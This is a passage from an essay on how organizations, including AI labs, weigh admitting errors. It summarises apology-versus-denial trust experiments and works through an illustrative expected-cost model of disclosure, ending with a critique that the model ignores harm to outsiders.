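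When the accusation was ignorance, the students were generally more willing to trust her after an apology. When it was dishonesty, they trusted her more after a denial. Kim and colleagues attributed the difference to how people judge skill and honesty. People accept that a skilled person can have a bad day, so they infer little about skill from one failure and can believe a promise to do better. But they assume that an honest person would never cheat, so they treat a single confessed deception as proof of dishonesty and give little weight to the promise.

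A second experiment, with 444 students, added an official ruling that the accountant was guilty or innocent. Students generally trusted her less if the ruling contradicted what she had said. But when she was guilty of deliberate misreporting, they rated her about the same on most measures whether or not she had lied about it. Kim and colleagues worried that this gives dishonest people an incentive to lie.

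Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017), in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, compared how denials and apologies affect trust in a company. They gave 282 students in Sweden invented news reports that an energy firm had bribed foreign officials. Some reports described the evidence as thin, and others said hidden cameras had filmed a bribe. On a scale of 1 to 7, students rated the company's integrity 3.59 after a denial and 2.44 after an apology when the evidence was thin, and 3.16 and 2.43 when a bribe had been filmed. Even with the stronger evidence, students were no more willing to rely on the company after an apology than after a denial.

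Fuoli and colleagues had expected the apology to work better than the denial when the evidence was strong. They offered several explanations for why it did not: the students found the film persuasive but not conclusive, Swedes may be inclined to believe a Swedish company would not lie, and the study measured only first reactions. A denial that is disproved a year later could do far more damage. They also suggested that employees, who place special weight on openness, might respond better to an apology than the general public does. That would be an important exception for an AI lab that depends on scarce researchers.

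These experiments suggest that an organization has a good reason to present its errors as failures of competence, since the accountant's tax return was the same in both versions and only the explanation differed. Most errors on the mistakes pages are failures of competence, such as unread inboxes and faulty spreadsheets, which are probably the least damaging to admit. Where critics alleged bad faith, organizations tended to apologize for something smaller. Altman admitted that a clause was bad but not that he had known about it, and Epoch AI admitted to poor communication but not to concealment. Neither response proves that the apology was calculated, since an innocent person would also deny a false accusation and organizations do often communicate badly.

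CEA's admission that it used dishonest marketing is the clearest exception in this record. An organization can make such an admission less damaging by showing what it has changed. Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi restate the finding that apologies work less well after moral failures, and cite evidence that people seem more sincere when they mention changes in procedure after a transgression.

### When disclosure pays

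An organization that knows of a hidden error can compare its loss from disclosing it, D, with its larger loss if outsiders expose the error, F. If the chance of exposure is p, disclosure leads to a smaller loss on average when D is less than p × F. For example, if the organization would lose 10 units of money or reputation by disclosing and 40 if exposed, disclosing is better on average when the chance of exposure is above 10/40, or 25 percent.

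The chance of exposure depends heavily on how many people know about the error. Suppose each of them independently has a 1 percent chance of revealing it in any year. The chance that all of them keep quiet for a year is then 0.99 raised to the power of the number of people. For 50 people that is about 0.61, so the chance of exposure is about 39 percent and disclosure is the better strategy. It is not the better strategy when only two people know, because the chance of exposure is then about 2 percent.

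All of these numbers are invented, and small changes to the assumptions can reverse the answer:

| Assumption | Threshold | Chance of exposure in a year | Cheaper on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people know | 25% | 39% | Disclose |
| Secrecy agreements cut each person's chance to 0.2% | 25% | 10% | Wait |
| A denial would halve the cost of exposure | 50% | 39% | Wait |
| Hiding the error would double the cost of exposure | 12.5% | 39% | Disclose |
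| Two people know | 25% | 2% | Wait |
| Two people know, and outsiders have a 30% chance of finding out themselves | 25% | 31% | Disclose |

The row on secrecy agreements roughly describes what OpenAI's exit papers might have achieved. People who know a secret also influence one another. If all 50 either spoke or stayed silent together, the chance of exposure would fall to 1 percent. In practice, one person who speaks may encourage others to do the same, which raises F because the organization then faces a series of stories.

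If Lu and colleagues' result reflects the benefit of owning up, the loss from disclosing (D) is small for honest errors, and scientists should disclose nearly all of them. If Kim's and Fuoli's results hold outside the laboratory, a firm denial reduces the loss from being exposed (F) when the accusation is dishonesty, which makes waiting attractive in the cases where the public most needs to know. Fear of disclosure also encourages waiting. A manager who expects to lose 20 by disclosing, when the real loss would be 10, will disclose only if the chance of exposure is at least 50 percent.

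The chance of exposure also grows with time. If two people know about an error and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it in any year, the chance that it comes out within 15 years is 26 percent, slightly above the 25 percent threshold at which disclosing becomes the better choice. An organization that expects to last for decades should therefore take the risk seriously even when few people know. Its managers may have less reason to, because they may leave before the error comes out. Suppose a manager would personally lose 10 by disclosing and 40 if exposed while still in the job, but has an even chance of leaving first and losing nothing. The manager would then gain from disclosing only if the chance of exposure were above 50 percent. If 50 people know, the chance of exposure within a year is about 39 percent, so the organization would gain from disclosing and the manager would gain from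 waiting.

One solution is to have someone other than the person an admission would hurt decide whether to make it, such as a board, an outside investigator or a new chief executive. Another is to tell people sooner and with less certainty, since admitting a small error early usually does less damage than admitting a larger one late. But an organization that discloses only part of an error can remain vulnerable over the rest, as Anthropic was between its July list and its September correction.

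The calculation also leaves out people outside the organization unless they can raise F by suing, complaining or talking to a reporter. These people include Hugging Face's customers, Australian patients and people waiting for a grant payment. An organization that followed the formula strictly would keep quiet about any error that only two people knew of and no outsider was likely to find, however much harm the error was doing.
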